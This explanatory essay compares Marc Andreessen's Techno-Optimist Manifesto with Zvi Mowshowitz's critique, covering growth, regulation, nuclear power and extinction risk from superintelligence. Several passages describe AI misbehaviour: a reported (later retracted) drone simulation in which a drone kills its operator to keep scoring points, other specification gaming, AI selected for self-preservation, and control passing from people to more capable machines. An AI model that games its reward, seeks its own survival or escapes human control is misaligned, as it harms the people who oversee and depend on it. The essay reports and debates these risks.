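# Zvi Mowshowitz's Responses to Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

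## What does the Techno-Optimist Manifesto say, and whom does it call the enemy?

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is an essay praising technology, free markets and economic growth, published by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on 16 October 2023. Andreessen wants AI to advance as fast as possible, describes slowing it as a form of murder, and lists "existential risk" as one of the names used by a campaign against technology. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read weekly roundup of AI news, was an unusual critic because he agreed with so much of the essay. He also wants more growth, more building and fewer rules in most fields, but he makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

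Andreessen made his name by co-writing Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founding Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. The firm invests in AI, and in March 2023 it led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI. Andreessen also writes essays that the technology industry reads closely, including "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011) and "It's Time to Build" (2020).

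In an interview with McKenzie, in *Bet on it*, Mowshowitz described roughly ten years of playing and writing about the card game Magic: The Gathering for a living, followed by sports betting, a failed medical start-up, and a job at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. In February 2020 he began to blog about Covid. The posts became weekly, and when the pandemic wound down he joked that weekly AI posts should replace them. His readers took him up on it. He dates his concern about existential risk from AI to about 2007. He also founded Balsa Research, a think tank that campaigns for more housing, reform of environmental review, and repeal of the Jones Act, which keeps foreign ships out of trade between American ports.

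ChatGPT was not yet a year old when the manifesto appeared. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The British government was about to hold a summit on AI safety, and the White House was preparing an executive order. Axios (2023) noted that the tech industry had also spent a decade being blamed for inequality, reckless disruption and misinformation. Andreessen was objecting to this mood as much as to any particular rule.

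### From growth to abundance

The essay runs to about 5,200 words in 15 parts, and Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, counted the phrase "We believe" 113 times. Many paragraphs are a single sentence, often stating a conviction without defending it. Instead of notes, Andreessen lists 56 "patron saints", who range from Adam Smith and Ada Lovelace to John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. The essay reads like a creed, but it also makes an argument in a fairly clear order.

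The manifesto opens with growth. Andreessen argues that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that a society that stops growing turns to fighting over what it already has. He sees only three possible sources of continued growth: population, natural resources and technology. Population is falling across the developed world, and natural resources have physical and political limits, which leaves technology. Technology lets people make more with less, and in his view it also made the growth of population and resource use possible in the first place.

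Andreessen argues that markets decide where technology goes. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that knowledge of what people want and can make is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and that prices bring it together in a way no central planner could. He answers the complaint that only the rich gain with an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, while the other 98% goes to the rest of society. He answers the fear of mass unemployment with comparative advantage, the principle that even a person who is best at everything does better to buy most things from others, because an hour spent on one task is an hour lost to another. Andreessen concludes that in a free market this guarantees high employment "regardless of the level of technology". That goes further than the textbook result, under which both sides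 gain from trade but nobody is guaranteed a particular wage. He addresses wages with a separate claim, that technology raises them by making each worker more productive.

The last step concerns intelligence and energy, which Andreessen calls the cornerstone resources of the process because they supply ideas and the power to make them real. He wants to place them in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He wants everyone on Earth to reach the energy use of the rich countries, and then a thousand times that. Physical goods should become as cheap as pencils. The population could grow to 50 billion, and further once people settle other planets. Andreessen denies that any of this is utopian. He claims to hold the economist Thomas Sowell's "constrained vision", in which people are flawed and change comes at the margin, a more modest view than his goals suggest.

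### Artificial intelligence and the charge of murder

Andreessen describes AI as the newest source of intelligence. He expects "an intelligence takeoff" that will expand human abilities "to unimagined heights", and he calls AI "a universal problem solver". On how much AI might eventually do, he is closer to the people who fear it than to those who think it weak or overhyped.

He disagrees with them about who will be in charge. "All the machines work for us," he writes, and later that people "will always be the masters of technology". He gives no reason for "always" in the essay, but in Huberman Lab's *Marc Andreessen*, a podcast interview from the same year, he argued that people build the machines and so decide when to turn them on and off. In the interview, he called the fear that an AI will wake up and decide to kill everyone fake, saying it had no grounding in how the technology works.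 He considered criminals and terrorists with AI tools a real problem, and proposed using AI to build better defences, such as vaccines against every possible kind of pathogen. The manifesto doesn't distinguish between real and fake fears in this way, though Andreessen had made the case at length in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World".

What they get instead is a moral charge. AI can save lives, he writes, "if we let it". Medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and AI could also prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Hence "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and to let people die for want of an AI that someone prevented from existing is "a form of murder". Laid out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

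1. AI can prevent deaths that will otherwise happen.
2. Whoever slows AI delays those remedies, so some people die who would have lived.
3. Knowingly blocking a remedy is morally equivalent to killing the people it would have saved.
4. Slowing AI is therefore a form of murder.

The essay calls the lost lives "murder" without stating why the two are morally equivalent. Andreessen made the comparison explicit in an interview with a sympathetic Pethokoukis, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. He borrowed the distinction between the seen and the unseen from the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat. He argued that people see the harm a new technology does but not the patient who dies because a treatment arrived five years late. He considered that death as real as any other and morally equivalent to shooting someone.

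The argument is serious even without the word "murder". Officials who approve a dangerous drug have to answer to its victims and the press, but they usually don't when they delay a good one. A society that counts only visible harm will therefore be too cautious, and some people will die as a result. But Andreessen also assumes, without saying so, that faster AI will not itself kill on a comparable scale, and Mowshowitz disagrees. Because Andreessen writes "any", his charge also covers a short delay, or a rule that slows one dangerous kind of system and leaves medical AI alone.

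Andreessen calls his position accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". The word links him to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and wants to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. The essay does not use the abbreviation, but its list of patron saints begins with two of the pseudonymous accounts that launched the movement, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord.

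### Nuclear power and the precautionary principle

Andreessen offers nuclear power as a precedent for the murder charge. He calls fission a "silver bullet" for nearly unlimited energy without carbon emissions, and says it is already available but mostly unused. He writes that President Richard Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the country did not build them. Andreessen blames bad ideas that "effectively outlawed fission", and he expects the people who hold them to try to stop fusion next.

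Andreessen most blames the precautionary principle, the rule that society should hold back a new technology until it is shown to be safe. He writes that it "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire", and that its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power, "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He told Huberman that an engineer can make a meltdown very unlikely but cannot prove that one will never happen, so a demand for proof works as a ban. He argued that the ban also does harm, since countries that turn down reactors burn coal when the sun sets and the wind drops. With Pethokoukis, he also cited the millions of people who die from the smoke of indoor wood fires because they lack modern energy.

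Andreessen's history is imprecise in places. The manifesto gives 2000 as the deadline for the 1,000 nuclear plants, but he said 1980 in both interviews. He also told both interviewers that Nixon created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he blames for the missing plants, but Gerald Ford signed the law creating it two months after Nixon resigned. He credits the precautionary principle to the German Greens of the 1970s, who became a national party only in 1980, while most accounts trace it to West German clean-air policy. Many of the principle's supporters also mean something milder than he does, for instance that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protective measures.

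None of these slips undermines the analogy. Its core is that people once fixated on a vivid but unlikely disaster from a powerful technology and gave up a large benefit that they never got to see. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that the same mentality now applies to AI and is "every bit as big a mistake". The analogy holds to the extent that the worst case for AI resembles the worst case for a reactor, a local accident that the rest of the world survives and learns from.

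### The enemies

The part of the essay headed "The Enemy" opens with a concession: "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." Andreessen then describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has gone on for six decades, "against technology and against life", under twelve names. In his text they run together in a single sentence. Sorted by subject, they are:

| Subject | Names on Andreessen's list |
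|---|---|
| Limits on growth and resource use | "sustainability", "Sustainable Development Goals", "de-growth", "the limits of growth" |
| What companies owe to people other than their shareholders | "ESG" (environmental, social and governance standards for investors), "social responsibility", "stakeholder capitalism" |
| Harm from technology and how to limit it | "existential risk", "Precautionary Principle", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" |

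A longer list of enemies follows, including stagnation, socialism, bureaucracy, monopolies, censorship and the credentialed expert. Axios, in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), took the quotation marks around the twelve names as a hint that Andreessen objects only to good ideas taken too far. That reading is generous, because in the sentence after those names he calls them "zombie ideas", many of them derived from Communism.

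Andreessen also doesn't maintain the distinction between ideas and people for long. His accusation of murder can only apply to people. He says "our elites" want "more suffering and death", and he attributes resentment and bitterness to those who hold the bad ideas, before inviting them to join him. He gave Pethokoukis a more careful account of the people who want AI regulation, comparing them to supporters of Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it evil, and bootleggers because they would get rich from the ban. In AI, he said, the Baptists sincerely believe in doom, and the bootleggers are a few large companies that want rules only they can afford to meet. This is a better argument than anything in the enemies list, because a reader can check which firms could comply with a proposed rule. However, showing that a company would profit from regulation doesn't show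 that its warnings are false.

Two of the twelve names had specific meanings to the people who worked under them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in 2002, about four decades after Andreessen says the campaign began, and researchers apply it to engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as to AI. Trust and safety is the work inside technology companies of limiting abuse, fraud and harmful content. The people who do it close scam accounts and take down threats. They don't work on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Andreessen had reason to know about this work because he sat on the board of Meta, which employs a large staff for it, as Axios pointed out.

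Listing these beside "de-growth" hides the differences between them. De-growth is the view that rich countries should produce and consume less, mostly for the sake of the environment, and its supporters reject the manifesto's opening premise that growth is progress. Someone who works on existential risk can accept that premise, along with the case for markets and nuclear reactors. Many in the field fear extinction because they hope for much the same future as Andreessen, with far more people living far better on many planets. They disagree with him about whether AI could prevent that future. His evidence about vaccines, electric light and falling prices is a fair reply to de-growth, but it doesn't address that disagreement.

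Andreessen defended the grouping to Pethokoukis, though not in the essay. He said the ideas go together, so if he knows your opinion on nuclear power, he basically knows all your other political views. That may often work as a rule of thumb about American politics, but it fits Mowshowitz poorly, since he runs a campaign to loosen environmental review and has feared extinction from AI since about 2007.

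## How did Mowshowitz answer Andreessen?

Andreessen and Mowshowitz were already disagreeing about AI four months before the manifesto. On 6 June 2023 Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay of nearly 7,000 words, and Mowshowitz replied two days later in his weekly roundup. In June Andreessen argued for several beliefs about AI that he only asserts in the manifesto, so the earlier exchange is the better guide to their disagreement.

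### Andreessen's June essay

The essay came out a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. As Shin reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (2023), Andreessen said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He calls the freakout a moral panic, in which people inflate a possibly legitimate concern into hysteria. His evidence is the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old alarms about new technologies. Andreessen later listed its Twitter account among the manifesto's patron saints. Past false alarms are a reason to be wary of a new one, but a collection of them can't show how often such warnings are wrong, because it leaves out the warnings that came true, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol.

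Andreessen then discusses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society through hate speech and misinformation, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last.

Andreessen thinks the fear of extinction rests on a "category error". Living things have goals because evolution made them fight to survive. AI, in his view, is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, so it wants nothing, and it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". He also considers the fear unscientific. He asks what would test the hypothesis, what would refute it, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. Without answers, he sees no reason to accept drastic precautions just because he can't rule out a catastrophe.

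Much of what Andreessen writes about the risk of extinction from AI concerns the people who believe in it. He gives three explanations for why the people building AI would sign a statement saying that it might kill everyone. Some, he says, are boasting, and he quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who said of Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Others make their living as safety researchers or ethicists and are "paid to be doomers". He says the rest belong to a cult, the latest in a long line of movements that expect the end of the world. He advises readers to watch what the builders of AI do and ignore what they say.

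The danger Andreessen does take seriously is that China will get ahead in AI. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers', Warns the Bigger Danger is China Gaining AI Dominance*, he urges the West to "lean into AI as hard as we possibly can".

Andreessen was more careful on one point in June than in October. In June he discussed extinction under one heading and hate speech and misinformation under another, and he brought up trust and safety only in the second discussion. There he also made the plea quoted in the headline of Gordon (2023), *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*. He noted that people who fear extinction dislike having their subject confused with the policing of speech, and that some had started calling it "AI notkilleveryoneism" to avoid this. So he already knew that "existential risk" and "trust and safety" were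 different things when he listed them in October as names for a single campaign.

### Mowshowitz's verdict

Mowshowitz replied briefly in *AI #15*, his roundup of 8 June 2023. He called Andreessen's arguments "remarkably and puzzlingly poor given the author", and took the essay and the reaction to it as proof that the era of name-calling would not end. He described Andreessen as worried only that AI might not advance as fast as possible on every front.

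The subtitle of Mowshowitz's roundup is "The Principle of Charity", after the rule that one should read an opponent's words in their most reasonable sense. In the introduction he wrote that two posts that week contained terrible arguments, although he respected both writers as thinkers and trusted them to want good things for the world. He had written detailed responses but deleted them after deciding that they were "completely missing the point". He said he was "deeply sympathetic" to Andreessen's underlying motives, though not to the method, and wanted instead to explain why intelligent people were writing this way. He published that explanation later in June as *The Dial of Progress*.

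He was also charitable about Andreessen's honesty. Elsewhere in *AI #15*, he said his bar for accusing an opponent of arguing in bad faith was so high that only one person had met it since he began the series. He was less patient with Mike Solana, editor of the technology publication Pirate Wires, who had written that nobody outside "a handful of Bay Area rationalists" really feared extinction and that the others were lying. Mowshowitz said he was more or less done with Solana on AI. He did not dismiss Andreessen in this way, although Andreessen had questioned his opponents' motives almost as freely.

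Mowshowitz referred his readers to other people for specific criticism. The AI researcher Sherjil Ozair called the essay "Cargo Cult Optimism", after the islanders said to have built imitation airstrips in the hope that planes would land. Paul Crowley, a software engineer, told the journalist Matthew Yglesias that the right word for Andreessen's case against extinction risk was "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's term for explaining why an opponent holds a view without first showing that the view is wrong. Yglesias welcomed the word because he had noticed that Andreessen offered no actual argument.

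The charge of Bulverism is only partly fair. Andreessen's remarks about a cult, salaries and boasting are all Bulverism, and they take up a lot of space. But his claim that AI has no goals and his demand for a testable hypothesis are arguments about AI. Mowshowitz himself quoted Emmett Shear, the co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who thought Andreessen was wrong on the merits but that "it isn't dangerous stop worrying" was at least a coherent position. Shear was contrasting this position with that of the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who accepted that AI might be an extinction risk but still dismissed the people raising the alarm as protecting their movement's reputation.

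Mowshowitz's own reply has a similar weakness. He deleted his rebuttal and promised a theory of what had caused the essay, so readers got a diagnosis of Andreessen instead of an answer to his arguments. He meant this kindly, but undecided readers of the roundup would have learned that the arguments were bad without learning why.

### Answers to other people

Mowshowitz gave some of the missing reasons elsewhere in the same roundup, in passages directed at other people. These passages address most of Andreessen's arguments about extinction.

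Andreessen advised people to watch what AI developers do, reasoning that they would stop if they truly expected extinction. In *AI #15*, Mowshowitz summarised a list by the researcher Daniel Eth of reasons why frightened developers might carry on. Some believe that somebody will build human-level AI anyway and would rather do it themselves. Others believe that their own work is harmless or reduces the danger overall. A few think the technology would be worth human extinction. Mowshowitz added money and career-building to the list. He didn't consider these good excuses, and he thought people should keep asking the companies to stop. But if even some of Eth's reasons are common, building AI doesn't show that a developer's fear of it is fake.

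He also answered the charge that people worry about AI because they are paid to. He endorsed an estimate by Janus, a pseudonymous AI researcher, that only about 300 people in the world were working on existential risk from AI, and that all of them would rather be doing something else, such as earning far more in technology or finance. Mowshowitz wrote that he would "love love love" to hear better arguments that the risk was low, so that he could turn to the useful things AI can do. This testimony can't settle whether the fear is correct, as he and Janus both acknowledged, but it does make salaries an unlikely explanation for it.

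The toaster argument is the most substantial part of Andreessen's case, and Mowshowitz discussed the issue behind it in response to a false news story. Vice had reported that a US Air Force drone killed its operator in a simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who told the story, said the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, so it killed the operator who kept forbidding strikes. When its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower used to send the orders. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that it was only a thought experiment.

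The economist Tyler Cowen took the story's rapid spread as a sign of "motivated belief" among people who worry about AI, which is close to what Andreessen meant by a moral panic. Mowshowitz conceded some of this, saying he had given too little weight to the possibility that the whole story was invented and grading the general reaction "needs improvement". But he still thought the behaviour plausible. He would expect the drone to remove whoever could veto a strike if a simulation rewarded it for kills, let it attack its own side and gave it some way to discover that option. He linked to the researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of real cases of specification gaming, in which AI systems had earned their reward in ways their designers never intended.

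None of the systems on such a list is alive or bears anyone ill will. They score well on the target people gave them, but the target turns out to differ from what those people wanted. A toaster can't do this because it doesn't search for ways to reach a target. So even if Andreessen is right that AI lacks desires in the way animals have them, the danger would remain. He could still reply that the known cases were small and that people noticed and fixed them. The question then is whether people could still do so with a system much more capable than they are.

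Andreessen's appeal to evolution has another problem. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had argued in Time magazine that competition would select for AI systems that behave selfishly and preserve themselves, whether or not anyone designed them that way. Mowshowitz put the point more simply in *AI #15*: when something fitter enters a system, whoever is less fit should beware. If Hendrycks is right, competition between companies, which Andreessen wants more of, could give AI a drive to survive without billions of years of natural selection.

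Mowshowitz partly accepted the demand for a testable hypothesis. He discussed a suggestion by the philosophers Daniel Rubio and Amanda Askell that the burden of proof falls on whoever is trying to change someone else's mind, and he called it a good starting point. He said that in key parts of alignment, the work of getting AI to do what people intend, the correct rule is "until you can prove this is safe, it is definitely not safe". This is very close to the precautionary principle that Andreessen attacks. But Mowshowitz added that whoever proposes the rule has to persuade others that it applies, which means that people who want to hold AI to a stricter standard than other technologies must argue for it.

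Mowshowitz also accepted much of the bootlegger argument. Grant Gallagher had written in Newsweek that powerful AI companies wanted rules that would penalise smaller rivals, and Mowshowitz replied that he would be delighted if people treated every proposed regulation with that much suspicion. He could imagine rules for AI that would be worse than none. But he thought AI was unusual because so many supporters of regulation already believed the standard case against it and were arguing for an exception. He thought repeating that case to them didn't address whether the exception was justified.

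### The manifesto in the November roundup

The manifesto contains less argument about AI than the June essay did. Andreessen left out the toaster comparison and the demand for a testable hypothesis, kept the assurance that machines will always work for people, and added the charge that deaths caused by slowing AI are a form of murder. By early November 2023, when Mowshowitz mentioned the manifesto in his weekly roundup, many replies had already appeared, and he wrote only one sentence about the latest.

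Zan Tafakri argued that people should be optimistic about human knowledge rather than technology as such. The distinction hardly matters for vaccines or electric light, because learning how they work and building them both turned out well. It matters more for superintelligence, since people might learn how to build it before they learn how to control it. Someone who is optimistic about knowledge could then want to wait until people know how to do both. A defender of Andreessen could answer that engineers usually learn to control a machine by building it and seeing what goes wrong, which is a good answer if people can survive the early mistakes.

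Mowshowitz didn't pursue the point himself. He noted that Tafakri had linked to many other criticisms of the manifesto and hoped that this "closes the book on that".

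## Why does Mowshowitz favour most technology but not superintelligence?

Mowshowitz had promised to explain Andreessen's June essay, and he did so in *The Dial of Progress*. The piece also covers Tyler Cowen, whose reply to the one-sentence statement on extinction had baffled Mowshowitz just as much. It is mostly about politics, and in it Mowshowitz accepts so much of Andreessen's outlook that he needs to defend his exception for superintelligence carefully.

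### One dial for all technology

Suppose a society has a single dial for how freely people may build and invent. When the dial is turned up, people build houses and power stations and start companies without asking permission, but there are more accidents and some workers lose their jobs. Turning it down lets more officials and neighbours say no, so life feels safer, but people never learn what they have missed. Those who believe in the dial think civilisation will perish if it goes too low.

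Someone who believes this has a reason to dismiss a warning about AI even if the warning is true. Ideally they would support progress in general and make a narrow exception for extinction, since "Progress is no use if you are dead." But they expect everyone else to interpret the exception as opposition to progress. They think governments would then tighten the rules on housing and energy as well, and regulate AI in ways that protect established companies and hamper ordinary uses without reducing the real danger. So they praise all technology, using whatever arguments work. In their view, serious efforts to prevent extinction have to go on quietly, among insiders who understand the distinction. Mowshowitz noted that Cowen had supported private technical work of this kind.

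Mowshowitz's best evidence for the dial theory is an exchange from March 2020. The economist Robin Hanson wanted to let small groups catch Covid on purpose, in isolation, to limit the total harm. Cowen replied that in practice this would amount to letting the virus spread, because "Only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". This was something like the dial theory, applied to another subject. Mowshowitz offers nothing comparable from Andreessen, though Andreessen's remark to Pethokoukis that opinions on technology come as a package fits the theory well.

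A simpler explanation is that Andreessen believes what he wrote. Some of the essay's readers thought that ordinary motivated reasoning accounted for both men. Mowshowitz's theory is also less charitable than he intended, because it defends Andreessen's intelligence by suggesting that Andreessen doesn't much care whether each of his arguments is true.

Mowshowitz discussed the theory with the economist Russ Roberts in EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023), recorded on 27 June and released on 7 August. He argued that the debate about extinction is shallow because people assume that everyone must be either for technological progress or against it. *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere*, a later essay in The New Atlantis, argues that Andreessen himself thinks in terms of the dial and turned it up to the maximum to write the manifesto.

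Mowshowitz grants that the dial partly exists, and if it were the only one, he would side with Andreessen. If he controlled it, he would "crank that sucker as high as it can go" on any practical margin, even though this would speed up AI too. He fears that the result might be extinction, but he would take the gamble "without my voice or hand trembling". He thinks a richer and more hopeful society would make better decisions about AI, and that people with something to look forward to would be more willing to make sacrifices to protect it.

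His exception therefore depends on society being able to treat AI separately, and he again uses Covid as evidence that it can. Official advice and public habits became more sensible about masks, surfaces and meeting outdoors. Mowshowitz credits the people who kept supporting the sensible version of each precaution and opposing the silly one. If they had decided that people couldn't follow such distinctions, nobody would have had a reason to draw them. One reader of the essay argued more simply that most people already want governments to regulate superweapons and don't think of them as "progress".

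The essay ends by offering a deal in which people who fear extinction would campaign harder for growth in other fields, and believers in the dial would move more of their own effort to those fields. Mowshowitz also suggested that his side might stop asking developers to slow down if developers spent as much on making AI safe as on making it more capable, a ratio the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had proposed. Andreessen evidently wasn't persuaded, since four months later he put "existential risk" on his list of enemies.

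### What he wants more of

Mowshowitz had begun working on his side of the bargain through Balsa Research before he offered it. In *Balsa Update and General Thank You*, Mowshowitz (2023) announced two months after the manifesto that the group's first big project would be the repeal of the Jones Act. The 1920 law limits domestic shipping to American-flagged ships that are built in America, crewed by Americans and at least 75% American-owned. In *Repeal the Jones Act of 1920*, he argues that after a century of this protection, the United States sends almost nothing by sea between its own ports and builds almost no ocean-going ships.

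Balsa Research pays for academic studies of what the Jones Act costs and whom repeal would hurt. It hopes the gains from repeal would be large enough to compensate the losers, including the unions that defend the law. The group does not lobby. In *Current Thinking Around the Jones Act*, it predicts that market forces and outside pressure will eventually dissolve the system, and it wants the groundwork to be ready. In *Balsa Update Springtime in DC*, Jennifer Chen, who runs the group from day to day, described breaking off this work in 2025 to fight a federal proposal that would have required American-built, American-flagged ships for 20% of the country's exports. In late 2026 shipping was still Balsa's top priority. The group was studying a temporary Jones Act waiver, which the government had extended to 15 November, for signs of trade that the law normally suppresses.

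Balsa's plan for environmental review is more radical. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes agencies study a project's effects before approving it, and opponents can sue, claiming that the paperwork is inadequate. Mowshowitz wants to replace this system with one in which an independent analyst weighs a project's costs and benefits within a fixed time and budget, and a panel of the affected groups then votes on it. People who suffered damage could still sue for compensation but could no longer stop the project. He thinks green energy would gain the most, because its benefits would finally count as much as its drawbacks.

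Mowshowitz wants Congress to act on housing because national politicians have more reason than local ones to respond to concern about high prices. Even homeowners agree that American homes cost too much, but many of them oppose new building nearby. The federal government also has influence over mortgages and building standards.

Mowshowitz applies the same instincts to AI, up to a point. In April 2023, when a Microsoft engineer complained that environmental rules were holding up new data centres, he called the delay "kind of terrible", even though companies train the systems he fears in data centres. His weekly roundups regularly open with "mundane utility", his term for everyday uses of existing AI, such as writing code or explaining a battle in a history book.

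That April he also adopted the economist Samuel Hammond's distinction between building more powerful models and finding more uses for existing ones. Hammond wanted to slow the first and speed up the second. Mowshowitz used to think that almost any successful AI product did harm, because it drew money into more powerful models. By 2023 so much money was arriving anyway that he no longer thought this effect always outweighed the benefits.

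### Why superintelligence would be different

Mowshowitz is willing to accept mistakes in most fields because people can correct them. When a reactor melts down or a drug turns out to be harmful, the people in charge remain in charge, so they can shut the reactor, recall the drug and write better rules. He thinks superintelligence could take away the ability to correct mistakes.

Mowshowitz argues that people run the world because they are the best at working out how to get what they want, not because they are the strongest animals. If someone builds a machine that is better at this, he expects control of the future to pass to the machine unless people find a way to prevent it. Once that happened, people would need the machine's cooperation to undo their mistake.

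Mowshowitz thought AI could be dangerous without being godlike. In April 2023 he objected to how the economist Alex Tabarrok had divided the danger into an alien superintelligence that annihilates the world and a tool that people use before they understand it. Mowshowitz thought this left out AI that is merely smarter, faster and cheaper than people. Even if researchers learned to make such systems do what their owners intended, he expected rival owners to give them different aims and let them act on their own. He thought a company that had staff approve each decision would lose to one that let its AI decide.

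This is a serious problem for Andreessen's assurance that people choose when to turn their machines on and off. A company could have a working off switch and still be unable to afford to use it. An accelerationist might answer that firms already can't do without computers and the power grid, and that nobody thinks the grid has taken over. Mowshowitz would have to reply that the grid has no plans of its own. His argument therefore requires AI to pursue goals over long periods as well as be clever.

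The step from losing control to dying out is more speculative. Mowshowitz argues that most ways a powerful system might arrange the world include no people, since it could use the land and energy they need for something else. But developers don't pick an AI's aims at random, and a system with modest aims might leave people alone. His main conclusion doesn't depend on this step, though. If people survived but permanently lost any say over their future, that would still be an existential risk by the usual definition and an error they couldn't correct.

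Some decisions might become irreversible long before then. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, cannot take them back. Other people can remove the safeguards, and may later find ways to make the model do far more than it could when it was released. Mowshowitz therefore accepted in December 2023 that his preferred rules would effectively ban open models above some level of ability. He wanted governments to register large data centres and any training run above 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in that autumn's executive order. He also wanted them to be able to halt training when a planned model looked as if it could threaten human survival. These rules would not cover most software or most uses of AI.

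### What a year of delay would have to achieve

A simple calculation, which neither man made, shows how much Andreessen's murder charge depends on faster AI not killing people itself.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI arriving a year earlier would prevent every one of that year's deaths, which is as generous to Andreessen as possible. Suppose also that the hurry slightly raises the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. The two effects cancel when

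60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075, or 0.75%.

If hurrying adds more than 0.75 percentage points to the risk of extinction, it kills more people on average than it saves. At one percentage point, the expected loss is 80 million lives, so a year's delay would save 20 million on balance. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the year's deaths, the break-even point falls to 0.075 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,300.

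These percentages refer to the risk added by going faster, and the total risk could be much larger. Someone might think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still oppose a delay, because they expect developers to waste the extra year or a more reckless country to use it to catch up. Anyone who wants to slow AI has to explain what people would do with the time.

The sum also leaves out everyone not yet born. Nick Bostrom argued in the essay "Astronomical Waste" that so many people could live in the future that preventing extinction matters far more than reaching new technology sooner. On that view, the break-even point is almost zero. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, disputes this reasoning and objects that people apply it to AI instead of the standard tools they use for other policies. The 0.75% figure doesn't rely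 on Bostrom's argument, because it counts only people alive now, and each of them once.

The calculation also omits factors that could raise or lower the break-even point. Most people who die in a normal year are old, whereas extinction would also kill every child, so counting years of life instead of deaths would lower it. AI might also end a great deal of pain and poverty, or help to prevent an engineered pandemic, which would raise it. Some people with only a few years left might accept a large risk for the chance of a cure for ageing. Many moral philosophers would add that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, a distinction that Andreessen ignores when he uses the word "murder". The calculation can't settle whether AI should go faster, because nobody knows the added risk, but it shows that a delay could lead to some deaths and still be the choice that saves the most lives.

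### Objections to the exception

Andreessen lists old false alarms about technology, which suggests that AI is only the latest technology to frighten people. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a deeper version of this objection. It argues that farming would have looked like the end of the world to hunter-gatherers, and in a sense it was, because their way of life disappeared. It adds that replacing humanity may look like the end of the world to us for the same reason.

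Hanson, for example, expects machines to replace biological humans eventually and regards them as our descendants. When Mowshowitz described this as expecting human extinction, Hanson objected to the word, and Mowshowitz revised the sentence to say that he himself would consider it extinction. They disagreed less about what might happen than about whether it would be bad. The comparison with farming does little to support Andreessen's case, because he promises that people will always be the masters of technology. The hunter-gatherers who took up farming also had human children, who could later choose to live differently.

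A milder objection is that AI will spread slowly enough for people to adapt, as they did to electricity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in "AI as Normal Technology". "AI is not normal technology", a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. That seems logically right, since a slow transfer of control would still be a transfer of control, though it would give people more chances to notice and stop it.

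Cowen complained that no one had even modelled the risk, and Mowshowitz had no good answer. Asked for a cost-benefit analysis of extinction, he wrote in April 2023 that he had "no idea how to usefully satisfy such requests". He didn't want to rest the case on one detailed story, because he thought listeners who doubted a single step would dismiss the whole danger. But when the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard argument with clear premises and a conclusion, Mowshowitz agreed that people who shared his own fears should have written one. He called their reasons for not doing so excuses.

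Existing estimates of the risk differed widely, even among worried people. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, put the chance that each new large model would kill everyone at about 7%. Mowshowitz thought the risk from training GPT-4 had been close to zero. Developers have since trained many larger models and none has killed everyone, which is evidence against Tallinn's figure. It is weaker evidence against Mowshowitz's argument, which concerns systems more capable than people. That also makes his argument hard to test before it is too late, as Andreessen had complained. Still, not knowing the risk is no reason to go faster, since Andreessen hasn't measured how much risk that would add either.

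A stronger objection from believers in the dial is that exceptions spread. Andreessen's example is nuclear power, but some of the best evidence comes from Mowshowitz's own campaigns. NEPA began as a requirement to study environmental effects, and by his account it came to impose years of paperwork on projects that raise no real environmental problem. The Jones Act has lasted a century, although he thinks it has ruined the industry it was supposed to protect. A law on superintelligence might turn out no better. Mowshowitz's answer is that a rule should apply only to the largest training runs, and that people who care about the details should stay and argue over them. This might work for the first version of a law, but he says less about how to keep later officials from widening it. A limit based on computing power could also catch more ordinary projects as computers get cheaper.

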